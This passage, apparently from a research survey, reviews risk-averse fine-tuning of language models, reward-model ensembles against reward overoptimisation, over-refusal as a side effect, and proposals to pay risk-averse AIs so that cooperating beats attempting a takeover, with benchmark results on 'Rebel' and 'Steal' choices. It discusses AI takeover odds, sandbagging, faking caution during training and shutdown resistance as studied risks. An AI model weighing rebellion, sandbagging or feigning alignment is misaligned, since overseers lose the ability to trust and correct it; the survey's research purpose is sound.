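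The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. An agent that learned it is bad to block one emergency exit would then learn nothing about blocking another. A second theorem lets similar outcomes share a reward, but the rewards of different groups are still independent. People's values are much more regular than this, so although the result shows how a catastrophe could arise, it doesn't establish that real proxies need so much information.

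Where the theorem applies, risk aversion does not avoid its conclusion. An agent with exponential utility maximises the average of a transformed proxy, and the transformation adds no information about what the designer wants. If each policy leads to one certain outcome, CVaR and the variance penalty also rank policies exactly as the proxy does.

The paper offers more support for limited optimisation. Its third theorem, "Goldilocks' Law", is about an agent with a KL penalty for drifting from the best uninformed policies. If some of those policies turn out better than others, some combination of proxy and penalty strength gives better results than they do, however few bits the designer can supply. Marklund and colleagues note that limiting an agent also limits its value, and suggest letting it keep learning what people want while it works. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the right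 proxy or penalty, and a designer who already has a faulty proxy may find that no penalty works, as with the delivery robot's scanner.

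## Language models fine-tuned on their worst outputs

Developers train chatbots with a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which normally includes a penalty for drifting from a reference policy. They first fine-tune a language model on examples of good answers. People then compare pairs of its answers, and the developers train a second network, the reward model, to give the preferred answer the higher score. The language model then answers many prompts, and reinforcement learning raises the average score minus a penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model. Each answer is one episode, and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word). The return varies because prompts differ and the model picks tokens partly at random. The tail consists of the prompts and answers with the lowest scores, such as a hostile comment that the model continues with an insult.

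### Training on the lowest-scoring answers

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) applies CVaR to this last stage. In each round, the model writes 128 answers. For the first 30 rounds it learns from all of them. It then learns from a steadily shrinking share of the lowest-scoring answers, which reaches the fraction α after 95% of training. With α = 40%, the last updates use 52 of the 128 answers. CeSoR tightened the risk level in the same way to prevent blindness to success. Starting with a model fine-tuned on positive or non-toxic text also helps, because it can already give some good answers to difficult prompts.

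The standard CVaR policy gradient can only make the kept episodes less likely. Chaudhary and colleagues instead use PPO, which compares each kept answer's score with a learned forecast of that score. An answer that scores above the forecast becomes more likely, even though it is among the worst in its batch.

They tested the method on GPT-2, a small model with 117 million parameters. It had to continue film reviews as positively as possible, and Wikipedia comments and web text without toxicity. They repeated the review task with GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. Existing classifiers supplied the rewards. The table gives the average score (higher is better) on the most negative or toxic prompts.

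| Task | Fine-tuned only | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, GPT-2 | −2.47 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Wikipedia comments, GPT-2 | 0.53 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| Web text, GPT-2 | 1.15 | 2.56 | 2.83 |
| Reviews, GPT-J | −2.47 | −1.51 | −1.11 |

The gains on the toxicity tasks were several times larger than the variation between training runs. The gain on reviews was less certain, and the GPT-J result comes from a single run that covered only 70% of the training data. The test also measures a slightly different tail, because it averages over the worst prompts, whereas training selects the worst answers.

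Average scores over all prompts rose too, from 4.29 to 4.58 on web text and from 1.01 to 1.24 for GPT-J. This is surprising, since the best risk-averse policy can't have a higher average than the best risk-neutral one under the same objective. But the reported scores don't include the drift penalty, so the risk-averse model may have gained by moving further from its starting point. Ordinary training may also have failed to reach its best policy, in which case training on difficult prompts would help even a designer who cares only about the average.

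Fluency, as measured by perplexity, fell slightly. Perplexity, which is higher when a model gives a text a lower probability, rose from 44.3 to 47.4 for GPT-2 on reviews and from 22.1 to 23.0 for GPT-J. Stricter settings raised it further. Reducing α from 40% to 20% increased GPT-2's average review score from 1.57 to 1.76 and its perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6. However, Chaudhary and colleagues calculated perplexity on a fixed set of existing texts, so it is weak evidence of whether the model's own continuations make sense. The variety of words and phrases in those continuations barely changed.

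One example suggests that the risk-averse model's text became less coherent. The prompt calls a film awful and its plot stupid, then stops after "The acting". The risk-averse model's continuation says the acting was fantastic and scores 0.69, compared with −1.50 for the ordinary model's continuation. The classifier rewards positive text whether or not it fits the review, and training on the lowest-scoring outputs pushes the model hardest toward positive text on the prompts where it fits worst.

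### One model for many risk levels

A developer who wants a different α with this method has to train another model. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, instead train one model that takes α as an input. They use another formula for CVaR:

CVaR_α(G) = max over η of { η − (1/α) · E[max(η − G, 0)] }

where G is the score of an answer minus its drift penalty. The best threshold η is the α-quantile, and a small network learns to predict it for each prompt and risk level. For a fixed η, maximising this expression is the same as maximising the average of min(G, η), the capped return used in Return Capping, which keeps good answers in the update. In most of their comparisons, this worked better than discarding all but the worst answers.

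The main experiments used Pythia-70M, a model even smaller than GPT-2. Liu and colleagues trained it at five risk levels from 0.1 to 0.9 and tested it at four levels in between. At a risk level of α = 0.2, on a task that rewards harmless answers, it scored 8.54, while a model trained separately for that level scored 8.58. The other results were similarly close. Writing the risk level into the prompt gave less control than using it to adjust the model's parameters.

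Their separately trained models, which use Chaudhary and colleagues' method, show more clearly what is lost through caution. The table gives each model's average score on its worst 20% and worst 80% of answers, and the second figure is close to an overall average. The review score is the probability that a continuation is positive, and the toxicity score is minus the probability that it is toxic.

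| Trained at | Harmlessness, worst 20% / 80% | Reviews, worst 20% / 80% | Toxicity, worst 20% / 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.9 | 5.57 / 8.74 | 0.29 / 0.89 | −0.292 / −0.094 |
| α = 0.5 | 5.75 / 9.10 | 0.45 / 0.84 | −0.174 / −0.083 |
| α = 0.1 | 8.48 / 9.14 | 0.66 / 0.79 | −0.105 / −0.086 |

On harmlessness and toxicity, the most cautious model did far better in the tail and slightly better overall, so caution did not visibly reduce reward. The expected trade-off appeared only on the reviews, where the worst fifth rose from 0.29 to 0.66 and the broader average fell from 0.89 to 0.79.

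That trade-off may not be real. The model trained at α = 0.9 also reportedly averages 0.69 on its worst 60% of reviews. Even if the next 20% all scored a perfect 1, the worst 80% could average at most (0.6 × 0.69 + 0.2 × 1)/0.8 = 0.77. The reported average of 0.89 for the worst 80% therefore can't come from the same set of answers. Separate runs might explain the mismatch, since the standard deviation between runs was about 0.25. But if the true value is 0.77 or less, there is no trade-off.

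Liu and colleagues do not specify how a developer should choose α, and they note that other fields that use CVaR have no accepted procedure either. Because a user could choose a large α to make the model less careful, the researchers recommend restricting users in medicine, law and emergency response to a tested range.

### Limits on the whole distribution of harm

In the review and toxicity tasks, a single score covers everything the developer wants. Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, instead trains a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm, then maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on average harm. Because the limit applies to the average, very harmless answers can offset very harmful ones.

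Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, propose Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), which compares the whole distribution of harm with that of a reference model. The idea behind it is first-order stochastic dominance. A new model is safer in this sense if, for every level of harm, it is no more likely than the reference model to exceed that level. In terms of quantiles,

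Q_new(u) ≤ Q_ref(u) for every u between 0 and 1

where Q(u) is the u-quantile of the harm. Suppose an answer can do no harm, moderate harm (5) or severe harm (10).

| Model | No harm | Moderate | Severe | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 80% | 15% | 5% | 1.25 |
| A | 85% | 12% | 3% | 0.90 |
| B | 94% | 0% | 6% | 0.60 |

Model A is safer than the reference under this definition. Model B has the lowest average harm, but it fails the test because it causes severe harm more often than the reference does.

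Strict dominance is hard to optimise, so RAD uses a softer condition:

∫₀¹ max{ Q_ref(u) − Q_new(u), 0 } du ≥ κ

This integral adds up the improvements at all quantiles but ignores any quantile that gets worse. It is 0.35 for model A and 0.70 for model B. With κ = 0.5, the condition would accept B and reject A, the opposite of what dominance requires. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the condition guarantees a safer tail only if the gaps in the other direction disappear, and say that these gaps typically approach zero as training converges.

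A designer can also give some quantiles more weight. Putting all the weight on the most harmful tenth of answers gives a CVaR version, while other versions gradually increase the weight towards the worst answers. The researchers trained seven versions of Qwen2.5-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters, three times each. The table shows the share of answers to ordinary test prompts that the cost model rated safe. For HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it shows how often another language model judged each version less or more harmful than Safe RLHF. The remaining comparisons were ties.

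| Weighting | Safe answers | Less / more harmful on HarmBench | Helpfulness against Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 92% | 38% / 40% | Similar |
| Around the 90th percentile | 88% | 40% / 32% | Lower |
| CVaR, worst tenth | 97% | 29% / 25% | Lower |
| Linear | 94% | 34% / 29% | Lower |
| Wang | 96% | 25% / 26% | Similar |
| Power | 96% | 30% / 21% | Similar |
| Exponential | 96% | 28% / 20% | Similar |

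The starting model gave safe answers 55% of the time and Safe RLHF 93%, so most of the improvement came from having any limit on harm. Two of the seven versions did no better than Safe RLHF on this measure. The same cost model was used to train the models and score their answers, so HarmBench is the more independent test. On HarmBench, the power and exponential versions had the clearest advantage.

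The CVaR version gave safe answers most often but lost helpfulness. Its average harm score was worse than Safe RLHF's, although its worst answers were less harmful. The power and exponential versions gained nearly as much safety with no measured loss of helpfulness, perhaps because they still give some weight to the less harmful answers. But the linear version does this too, and it lost helpfulness, so the weighting needs testing on each task.

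### Ensembles of reward models

All these methods rely on the reward model to score answers accurately. If it wrongly gives an answer a high score, the mistake won't show up in the low-scoring tail.

An early remedy was to train several reward models and mark down answers on which their scores differ. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared two cautious rules for combining the scores. One takes the lowest score, and the other takes the mean minus λ times the variance. Suppose three reward models score one answer 9, 2 and 1, and another 3.5, 3 and 3. The first answer has the higher mean, but both rules rank the second higher, by 3 to 1 under the lowest-score rule and by 3.1 to −2.3 under the variance rule with λ = 0.5. However, the variance rule can still rank an answer above an alternative that every reward model scores higher.

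Coste and colleagues used a much larger reward model in place of human judgement. They trained five small reward models on its preferences, and in some tests they deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong. When the language model wrote up to 12,500 answers and returned the best-scoring one, the ensembles raised true quality by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Under PPO, the cautious rules also needed a small drift penalty. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times larger to stop true quality from falling during training, and this larger penalty noticeably reduced performance. Caution about the reward therefore improved the answers here, because they would otherwise have been optimised for the reward models' mistakes.

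Later in 2023, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues reported in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward models but don't eliminate it, because an ensemble can't detect a mistake that all its members share. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately worked better than ensembles like those of Coste and colleagues, whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

Several later papers try to reduce the computing resources that multiple reward models require. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) shares one network among the reward models, with a separate final layer for each, and takes the lowest score. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) aims to measure uncertainty with a single trained reward model. Both original rules remain in use, and *Mitigating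 Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes them as effective ways to combine several reward models.

### Refusals and empty answers

A language model can improve its worst outputs by answering difficult requests better or by refusing them. Whether it also refuses easy requests depends partly on how the developer defines "worst". Chaudhary and colleagues rank answers to all prompts together, while Liu and colleagues calculate CVaR separately for each prompt and then average the results.

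Suppose 90% of requests are ordinary and 10% are risky. A good answer scores 5 and a refusal scores 0. Answers to ordinary requests are always good, but one in five answers to risky requests is harmful and scores −10.

| Policy | Mean | CVaR over all answers, α = 5% | CVaR per request, α = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 4.7 | −1 | 3.5 |
| Refuses risky requests | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |

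When all answers are ranked together, refusing every request scores as well as refusing only the risky ones. Once a tenth of the answers are refusals, they fill the tail, and the answers above it don't affect the objective. The per-request version still penalises refusing ordinary requests. A larger α also helps. With α at the 40% that Chaudhary and colleagues used for reviews, ranking all answers together gives 4.25 for answering everything and 3.75 for refusing the risky requests.

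Chaudhary and colleagues checked for empty answers and found that the risk-averse model wrote about as many tokens as the ordinary one, or more, throughout training. The model was therefore not falling silent, but it had little occasion to refuse, because its task was to continue a text rather than answer a question. Bland text would also score well on the toxicity tasks, though not on the reviews, where the model is rewarded for enthusiasm.

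Liu and colleagues do not report refusals or helpfulness in their main results. Their harmlessness task rewards only the absence of harm, so a model that refused every request might score very well. They also used a second language model as a judge, but it too rated safety. They may therefore have found no trade-off on this task only because they did not measure any loss of helpfulness.

Chittepu and colleagues warn that training for harmlessness can lead to refusals but do not count them. Their results hint at refusals, however. When the CVaR version's answer was less helpful than the starting model's, it was still safe 92% of the time, compared with 61% for Safe RLHF. Refusals could explain this, but so could vague answers. HarmBench can't show whether the model refuses too often, because refusing is the right response to a harmful request.

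The quality score in Coste and colleagues' experiments guards better against passivity, since it reflects which answers people prefer overall, and a useless answer would presumably score lower. Researchers could test the other methods by giving each model harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and reporting the number of refusals alongside the tail score. The comparison should include an ordinary model that refuses the same share of requests at random.

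## Language models trained to be risk-averse about resources

The training methods covered so far make an agent cautious about its return, a score its designer computes. An agent trained this way might still gamble with money or computing power. In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a report from the research organisation Forethought, the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AI systems to be cautious about those resources themselves.

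Thornley and MacAskill are worried about misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers didn't intend, such as making as many paperclips as possible. Developers who noticed such a goal would modify the AI or shut it down, so it has little to lose by trying to seize power. To give it something to lose, they suggest that developers pay it for its work and, after some vetting, let it spend the money as it likes. A risk-neutral AI with an even chance of taking over the universe would demand more than half of the universe's resources to cooperate, even if it fully trusted the offer. An AI that values each further dollar less than the one before might settle for very little.

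### The price of cooperation

Thornley and MacAskill recommend exponential utility over the AI's wealth w, which includes the present value of its future payments:

u(w) = 1 − exp(−βw)

Adding 1 to the usual utility formula changes no choices, but it sets the utility of having nothing to 0 and the upper limit to 1. With the paper's example value of β = 0.01 per dollar, $100 has a utility of 0.63, $500 has a utility of 0.993, and the whole universe has a utility of almost exactly 1.

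Suppose the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and would leave it with nothing if it failed. Rebelling is then worth 0.50. Suppose it also thinks there is only a 51% chance that the developers will keep a promise to pay it x dollars. Cooperating is worth 0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01x)), which exceeds 0.50 when

exp(−0.01x) < 1 − 0.50/0.51 = 1/51

The payment must therefore exceed 100 · ln 51 = $393.18, or $394 in whole dollars. If the AI discounts future money at 10% a year, this is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day. For an AI that writes 100 tokens a second, that is roughly 1.2 cents per million tokens, which Thornley and MacAskill put at about 0.1% of what customers paid for the best models in 2026.

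If p is the AI's estimate of its chance of a successful rebellion and t is its trust in the payment, the general condition is

x > (1/β) · ln[ t / (t − p) ]

With p at 50%, the required payment falls to $82 if trust (t) rises to 90%, and rises only to $622 if trust is 50.1%. If t is no higher than p, no payment is large enough. The developers' credibility therefore matters far more than the size of their offer.

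The AI could also be much less risk-averse. With β = 0.000001, it is roughly indifferent between a sure $1,000 and an even chance of $2,001 or nothing, so it is almost risk-neutral about everyday sums. Its cooperation would then cost about $3.9 million, or roughly $1,000 a day. Thornley and MacAskill argue that a day's work from a superintelligent AI would be worth much more than that.

Exponential utility has two features that suit this purpose. The AI's choices don't depend on its existing wealth or on unrelated risks, so it doesn't become bolder as its savings grow, and trainers needn't know what it owns. It also resists the argument that a risky bet becomes sensible if repeated often enough. For independent gambles X and Y,

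CE(X + Y) = CE(X) + CE(Y)

where CE is the certainty equivalent. An AI that prefers to refuse a gamble once will therefore also refuse a thousand independent copies of it.

### Too much aversion leads to theft

The delivery robot stayed in its dock when its risk aversion was too high. An AI working for pay earns nothing by idling, so too much risk aversion instead leads it to prefer a small, almost certain gain to a larger but less certain payment. In Thornley and MacAskill's example, the AI can either cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success.

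| β per dollar | Utility of cooperating | Utility of stealing $10 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.09 | Cooperate |
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.63 | Steal |

The AI switches to stealing at β ≈ 0.072, about seven times the value in the paper's example. Even at β = 0.01, it would steal if it could take a little over $70 with the same 99% chance. A larger salary would hardly help, since a 51% chance of unlimited wealth has a utility of only 0.51, slightly less than that of a 99% chance of stealing $73. But if the AI were 95% confident that it would receive the $394 payment, it would resist any theft below about $280.

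Exponential utility also gives enormous weight to losses. At β = 0.01, the AI refuses any gamble with more than a 1-in-22,000 chance of losing $1,000, however much it might win. Thornley and MacAskill count this as a safety feature, because an AI that won't invest its wages can hardly use them to gain power. But an AI that treated its employer's money the same way would be nearly useless for many kinds of business.

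### Getting useful work from a cautious AI

Thornley and MacAskill argue that an AI that is risk-averse only about its own resources needn't be risk-averse with its employer's money, because the employer can design its pay to encourage other attitudes to risk. Investment firms do something similar with traders, who are usually cautious with their own wealth but earn bonuses for taking sensible risks with the firm's.

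For example, let y measure the success of a project from 0 to 1, and pay the AI

x = −100 · ln(1 − 0.98y)

At β = 0.01, this scheme gives the AI a utility of exactly 0.98y, where y is the project's degree of success from 0 to 1. Complete success earns $391 and half success earns $67. The AI is therefore indifferent between a guaranteed half success and an even chance of complete success or failure. This makes it risk-neutral about the project, though it is still risk-averse about money. The scheme works only if the employer can measure y.

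Thornley and MacAskill argue that an AI need not lose interest in earning more as it gets wealthier, because a utility function describes choices between gambles and implies nothing about effort. Rich people work less for an extra dollar because they dislike the effort, and Thornley and MacAskill think developers can probably train AI systems not to dislike it.

They also think that payment could make a misaligned AI more useful by discouraging it from sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse than it can. Suppose that solving a safety problem would lower the AI's chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%, and that it keeps its fee if a rebellion fails. It will solve the problem if

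0.49 + 0.51 · u(x) > 0.50

At β = 0.01, this requires a fee of only $1.99, whereas a risk-neutral AI would demand almost 2% of the universe. The fee covers only this piece of work, and preventing the rebellion itself still costs $394.

Paying an AI is harder when developers cannot judge its work, as with research on aligning AI. Thornley and MacAskill suggest auditing parts of the work, having another AI criticise it, or paying later, when people can evaluate it better. Delaying payment by five years raises the $394 offer to about $633. In an online discussion of the proposal, one critic objected that developers who bribe an AI get work only as good as they can measure. Paying later answers this objection only if developers learn to judge the work before they have to rely on it.

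### Objections to paying AIs

Developers cannot pay an AI to cooperate if it is almost certain that it would succeed in a rebellion. An AI that puts its chance of success at 99% would have to be even more confident that the developers would keep their side of the deal. Thornley and MacAskill concede this, and hope to make deals with earlier, weaker systems or with the same system earlier in its training. These systems could reveal their own misalignment and help to align their successors. Critics in the online discussion replied that risk-averse AIs might wait until a takeover was more likely to work.

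One critic saw a possible advantage in risk-neutral AIs, because they might attempt a takeover when the odds were poor, and a failed attempt would be powerful evidence that AI is dangerous. A co-author of the proposal replied that such an AI might need more than a 1% chance of success before it would try, which is a large risk to take for evidence, and suggested that developers instead give a risk-averse AI some money and see what it bought. The critic still expected people to take a failed takeover more seriously than a laboratory demonstration, but thought that risk-averse AIs would probably be better overall.

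The same critic raised a form of passivity in which an AI becomes so cautious that it neither rebels nor accepts a deal. The $394 example excludes this because cooperating can't leave the AI worse off than it started. Revealing a hidden goal could, because the developers might respond by changing it. Suppose the AI sees a 2% chance of a response that it considers as bad as losing $400. At β = 0.01, that possibility alone adds 0.02 × exp(4) = 1.09 to the average of exp(−βx), compared with a total of 1 for staying silent. No payment can then persuade the AI to confess. Developers who want confessions would have to remove this danger as well as pay.

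Training could also change more than the AI's attitude to money. According to one theory that Thornley and MacAskill discuss, a language model learns many characters from its training text, and further training makes some of them more prominent. Training for risk aversion might bring out characters who are timid, unambitious, easily satisfied or full of regret after a lost bet. Only some of these would be harmless. Thornley and MacAskill recommend experiments to find out which appear, and suggest adding stories about well-behaved, risk-averse characters to the training text.

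They want to shape an AI's desire for resources rather than remove it. Removing it might seem safer, but they doubt that this is feasible, because money and computing power help with almost any goal and many training tasks reward acquiring them. They also recommend real payments, because an AI that was cautious about made-up points might still take large risks for money.

If a small payment can win an AI's loyalty, someone else could try to outbid the developers. Thornley and MacAskill reply that the AI would usually trust its developers more, and that a larger offer can't make up for lower trust. At β = 0.01, the AI would prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the whole universe. However, an outsider could avoid the problem of trust by paying in advance. If the AI has 51% trust in the developers' promise of $394, the outsider can outbid them with $70 up front. If it has 99% trust,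 the outsider would have to pay more than $350, so a long record of paying on time protects the developers better than a large promise does.

Another objection concerns AIs with good aims. Critics argued that an AI trying to solve alignment or run a large company must sometimes take risks to gain resources. Thornley and MacAskill agree that their proposal fits badly with an AI whose only aim is to maximise human welfare. It might refuse a very beneficial instruction because of a tiny added risk of catastrophe. Payment would help if the AI could use it to soften the catastrophe. If the chance of being able to do so is q, the AI will accept an instruction that multiplies the risk by up to

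1 / (1 − q)

This factor is 2 when q is 50% and 10 when q is 90%. But if the risk is very small, an instruction could easily multiply it by 1,000, and the AI would then obey only if q were above 99.9%. They therefore recommend combining risk aversion with an AI that follows instructions within fixed rules. For that AI, a serious breach of the instructions or the rules would count as a catastrophe, so obeying would usually be the safest choice.

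Companies might not want the deals even if AIs accept them. One critic doubted that a company would deploy a model that admitted it was misaligned. The company might instead retrain the model until it stopped accepting deals, which could favour models with more worrying motives. The proposal therefore also depends on companies honouring an agreement even when retraining looks easier.

### From hundred-dollar bets to astronomical ones

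In practice, developers can train AIs only on small gambles, but a chance to seize power would be an enormous one. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark, RiskAverseOOD, to measure how well caution learned on small gambles carries over to much larger ones. "OOD" is short for "out of distribution", or outside the range of the training data.

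In each question, the model chooses between gambles for money it is told it can spend as it likes. Training uses prizes of up to $100, while the tests go up to $10 million and then to astronomical sums. The largest sums would far exceed the world economy, so the model is instructed to treat them as multiples of what $10 billion can buy today. "Cooperate" is the best option for an agent with β = 0.01, while "Rebel" offers a higher average prize at greater risk.

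The researchers tried several methods on Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on worked answers. Tie training does the same but includes questions in which two or more options are equally good. Direct preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to train the model to favour the cautious one over the risk-neutral one. Activation steering adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal signals as it runs, without changing its parameters.

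| Method | "Cooperate" at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 70% |
| Tie training | 70% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 52% |
| Activation steering | 39% |

These are large changes, given that the stakes are up to 98 orders of magnitude higher than in training. But even the best models chose the risky option about 30% of the time. If each choice were independent, a model with that rate would have a 97% chance of rebelling at least once in ten opportunities. The risky answers may instead be concentrated in certain kinds of question, which could make a model reliable in some situations and dangerous in others. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models' caution is not yet consistent enough to serve as a failsafe.

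The researchers also trained a reward model to score written reasoning about gambles. In 99.6% of pairs, it scored reasoning with the right degree of risk aversion above reasoning that was risk-neutral or too cautious. Comparing reasoning is easier than choosing well between gambles, but such a model could supply the reward in later training. The main effects also appeared in smaller and larger Qwen models and in Gemma and Llama models.

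An earlier abstract of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* reported slightly lower rates: 65% for supervised fine-tuning, 67% for tie training and 46% for preference optimisation. At that stage, activation steering worked poorly on Qwen and Gemma but better on Llama. The abstract also reported that training did not significantly reduce scores on MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and that the caution partly carried over to choices about computing time, lives saved and a user's money.

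That last result is only partly good. Thornley and MacAskill want the AI to be cautious with its own money but still willing to take risks for a user who wants them. An AI that is equally cautious with the user's money is less useful.

### Training a cautious character

A model trained on menus of gambles might learn only how to answer such menus. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a general disposition instead. They wrote a constitution, a short description of an agent for the model to become. This agent prefers modest, reliable pay to risky or unsanctioned ways of getting rich, but is "risk-averse, not timid" and accepts clearly good bets. Its β is 0.01 per dollar unless the developers specify another value, and it follows users' own risk preferences when handling their resources.

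The training method is called distillation. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, has the constitution in its prompt. Another copy, the student, doesn't. The student answers a question, and for each token y that it writes, the researchers calculate

r = ln π_student(y) − ln π_teacher(y)

where π is the probability that each copy gives to the token. If r is positive, training makes that token less likely in future, and if r is negative, more likely. For instance, a word that the student uses with probability 20% but the teacher with only 5% has r = ln 4 ≈ 1.4, so the student learns to use it less. The average of r estimates the KL divergence of the student from the teacher, so the student gradually comes to write as if it had read the constitution.

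The training questions were 960 open-ended situations, such as whether to leave a secure job for a better-paid but less secure one. None asked the student model to choose among gambles with stated odds, so the benchmark's format was new to it. Dhoot and colleagues trained four models, each with twelve versions of the constitution. They compared these with models trained directly on the benchmark's low-stakes questions using three of Zhang and colleagues' methods.

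The table shows two rates for each model. The first is how often it chose "Cooperate" over "Rebel", averaged over three levels of stakes. The second, from a separate set of questions, is how often it chose "Cooperate" over "Steal", the option that a model with β = 0.1 would prefer. The columns for trained models use the constitution or method that scored highest on the first rate.

| Model | Untrained | Character training | Direct training |
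|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44% / 60% | 54% / 55% | 69% / 96% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10% / 79% | 86% / 76% | 66% / 96% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19% / 68% | 39% / 63% | 43% / 58% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14% / 82% | 91% / 62% | 89% / 99% |

Character training greatly increased cooperation in the two Gemma models but had a much smaller effect on the Qwen models. With the constitution in their prompt, all four models cooperated 85% to 88% of the time, so the Qwen models could play the cautious character but did not learn it from training. The comparison somewhat favours character training, because it uses the best of twelve character-training runs but the best of only three direct-training runs.

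The constitution's wording made a large difference. In Gemma-4-31B, constitutions that described what the agent is like led to an average cooperation rate of 80%, compared with 57% for constitutions that gave it procedures to follow. Adding worked examples usually made the results worse. Content also mattered. The untrained model cooperated 14% of the time, and a constitution for a risk-seeking character reduced this to 3%, while one about a friendly keeper of a mineral museum left it close to the untrained rate, at 19%.

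### Over-caution and other side effects

Gemma-4-31B had the highest cooperation rate of the character-trained models, but it had learned to be too cautious. Dhoot and colleagues gave it 64 choices in which an agent with β = 0.01 should accept a favourable gamble and an agent with β = 0.1 should refuse. The model was too cautious on all 64, and it answered without doing the calculation its constitution required. The same mistake leads an overly cautious AI to steal $10 instead of working for an uncertain $394.

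The "Steal" questions also suggest over-caution, since the model chose "Cooperate" less often after training than before with all twelve constitutions. They measure over-caution less precisely, however, because in the first question of the set a risk-neutral agent would also choose "Steal", which has the higher average prize. Tie training protected the same model almost as well against "Rebel" and nearly eliminated "Steal", although the questions closely resembled its training data.

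The researchers therefore changed the format by hiding the decision inside a longer task, asking the model to act through a software tool, replacing numerical odds with words such as "likely", or having the model divide a budget instead of picking an option. On these tests, the best character-trained Qwen models made the right choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for the directly trained versions. On the Gemma models, direct training did as well or better.

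The strong Qwen results are surprising because the Qwen models did poorly on the menus. The difference may arise because the menu instructions told the models to think briefly and return only a label, while the constitution told them to write out the calculation. The other tests did not include these menu instructions. When the models had to divide a budget, the directly trained ones often answered in the format they had learned and put all of it into the gamble.

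Caution also spread unevenly between resources. With its best constitution, Gemma-4-31B chose the option that suits β = 0.01 much more often for computing time (81%, up from 23%), but no more often for lives saved (15% before and after) and only slightly more often for a user's money (26%, up from 21%). The constitution limits caution to the agent's own resources, so the small change for a user's money may be a success. Tie training raised the rate for a user's money to 81%, which suggests that the tie-trained model would impose its own caution on its users.

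The largest consistent side effect was that all four models became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards to larger later ones, which could make some deals more expensive. If the $394 payment were delayed by five years, it would have to rise to about $633 for an AI that discounted future money at 10% a year, but to nearly $3,000 for one that discounted it at 50%. Daily wages would be less affected. The models' tendency to seek power changed modestly, and their tendency to seek wealth hardly changed. The tendency to resist shutdown rose in some models and fell in others.

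Average scores on MMLU-Redux stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the untrained models' scores, and scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, rose for three of the four models. This shows that the models kept their knowledge, but it is weak evidence against passivity, because a multiple-choice test does not measure how much work a model will do or which risks it will take for a user.

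### What answers about lotteries can show

In both studies, the models chose between imaginary gambles. Their answers show that training on small prizes, or on a written character, can change choices in situations outside the training. Models' attitudes to risk may also be fairly stable across tasks. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reports that five of six models kept nearly the same order of caution across three tasks. But *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that the attitudes of several leading models changed with the size of the prize, so tests need to cover a wide range of stakes.

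The link to real behaviour is much weaker. "Rebel" in these questions is only the researchers' label for a risky gamble, and choosing it involves no deception, theft or harm. A model might choose it in a quiz and still refuse to break its developers' rules. Another might always take the safe lottery but rebel when it saw a real opportunity, perhaps because it didn't recognise the situation as a gamble. The cooperation rate therefore doesn't set an upper or lower limit on how often a model would behave well.

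The questions also state the odds, which a real AI would have to estimate. At β = 0.01, an AI that has learned exactly the right attitude to risk could still rebel if it overestimates its chance of success. Suppose it thinks the developers are 80% likely to keep their word, and its true chance of taking over is 10%. If it believes that chance is 90%, it will refuse every offer.

Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge that an AI with a strong desire for vast resources might fake caution during training, because it knows what its trainers want, and rebel later. They hope to instil caution before a model becomes capable of such planning. In support, they cite an experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues in which 32 training examples were enough to make GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles and describe itself as risk-averse. The result suggests that models can learn this behaviour quickly, but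 it isn't evidence that the behaviour would survive a conflict with a goal the model already had.

They also propose training with real stakes. In one method, the developers would run the lottery that the model chooses and let it spend any winnings. In another, they would pay the model during ordinary reinforcement learning, using a formula that makes its expected utility rise in step with its expected return. The model would then learn to do its tasks and to be cautious about money at the same time. Real payments would also improve tests, but no test could safely offer the model a real chance of taking over the world.

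Tests with real payments could also measure passivity, which the current questions don't measure. In a typical question, the model has just completed a task and only has to choose its prize. A more informative test would make the model earn the money, offer it a risky shortcut and a chance to steal a small amount safely as it works, and record how much of the work it finished.

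## How cautious current models are and what caution costs

The models that learned to choose "Cooperate" had extra training in caution. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, a study by Rethink Priorities, measured how cautious nine recent models are without that training.

### Certainty equivalents of current models

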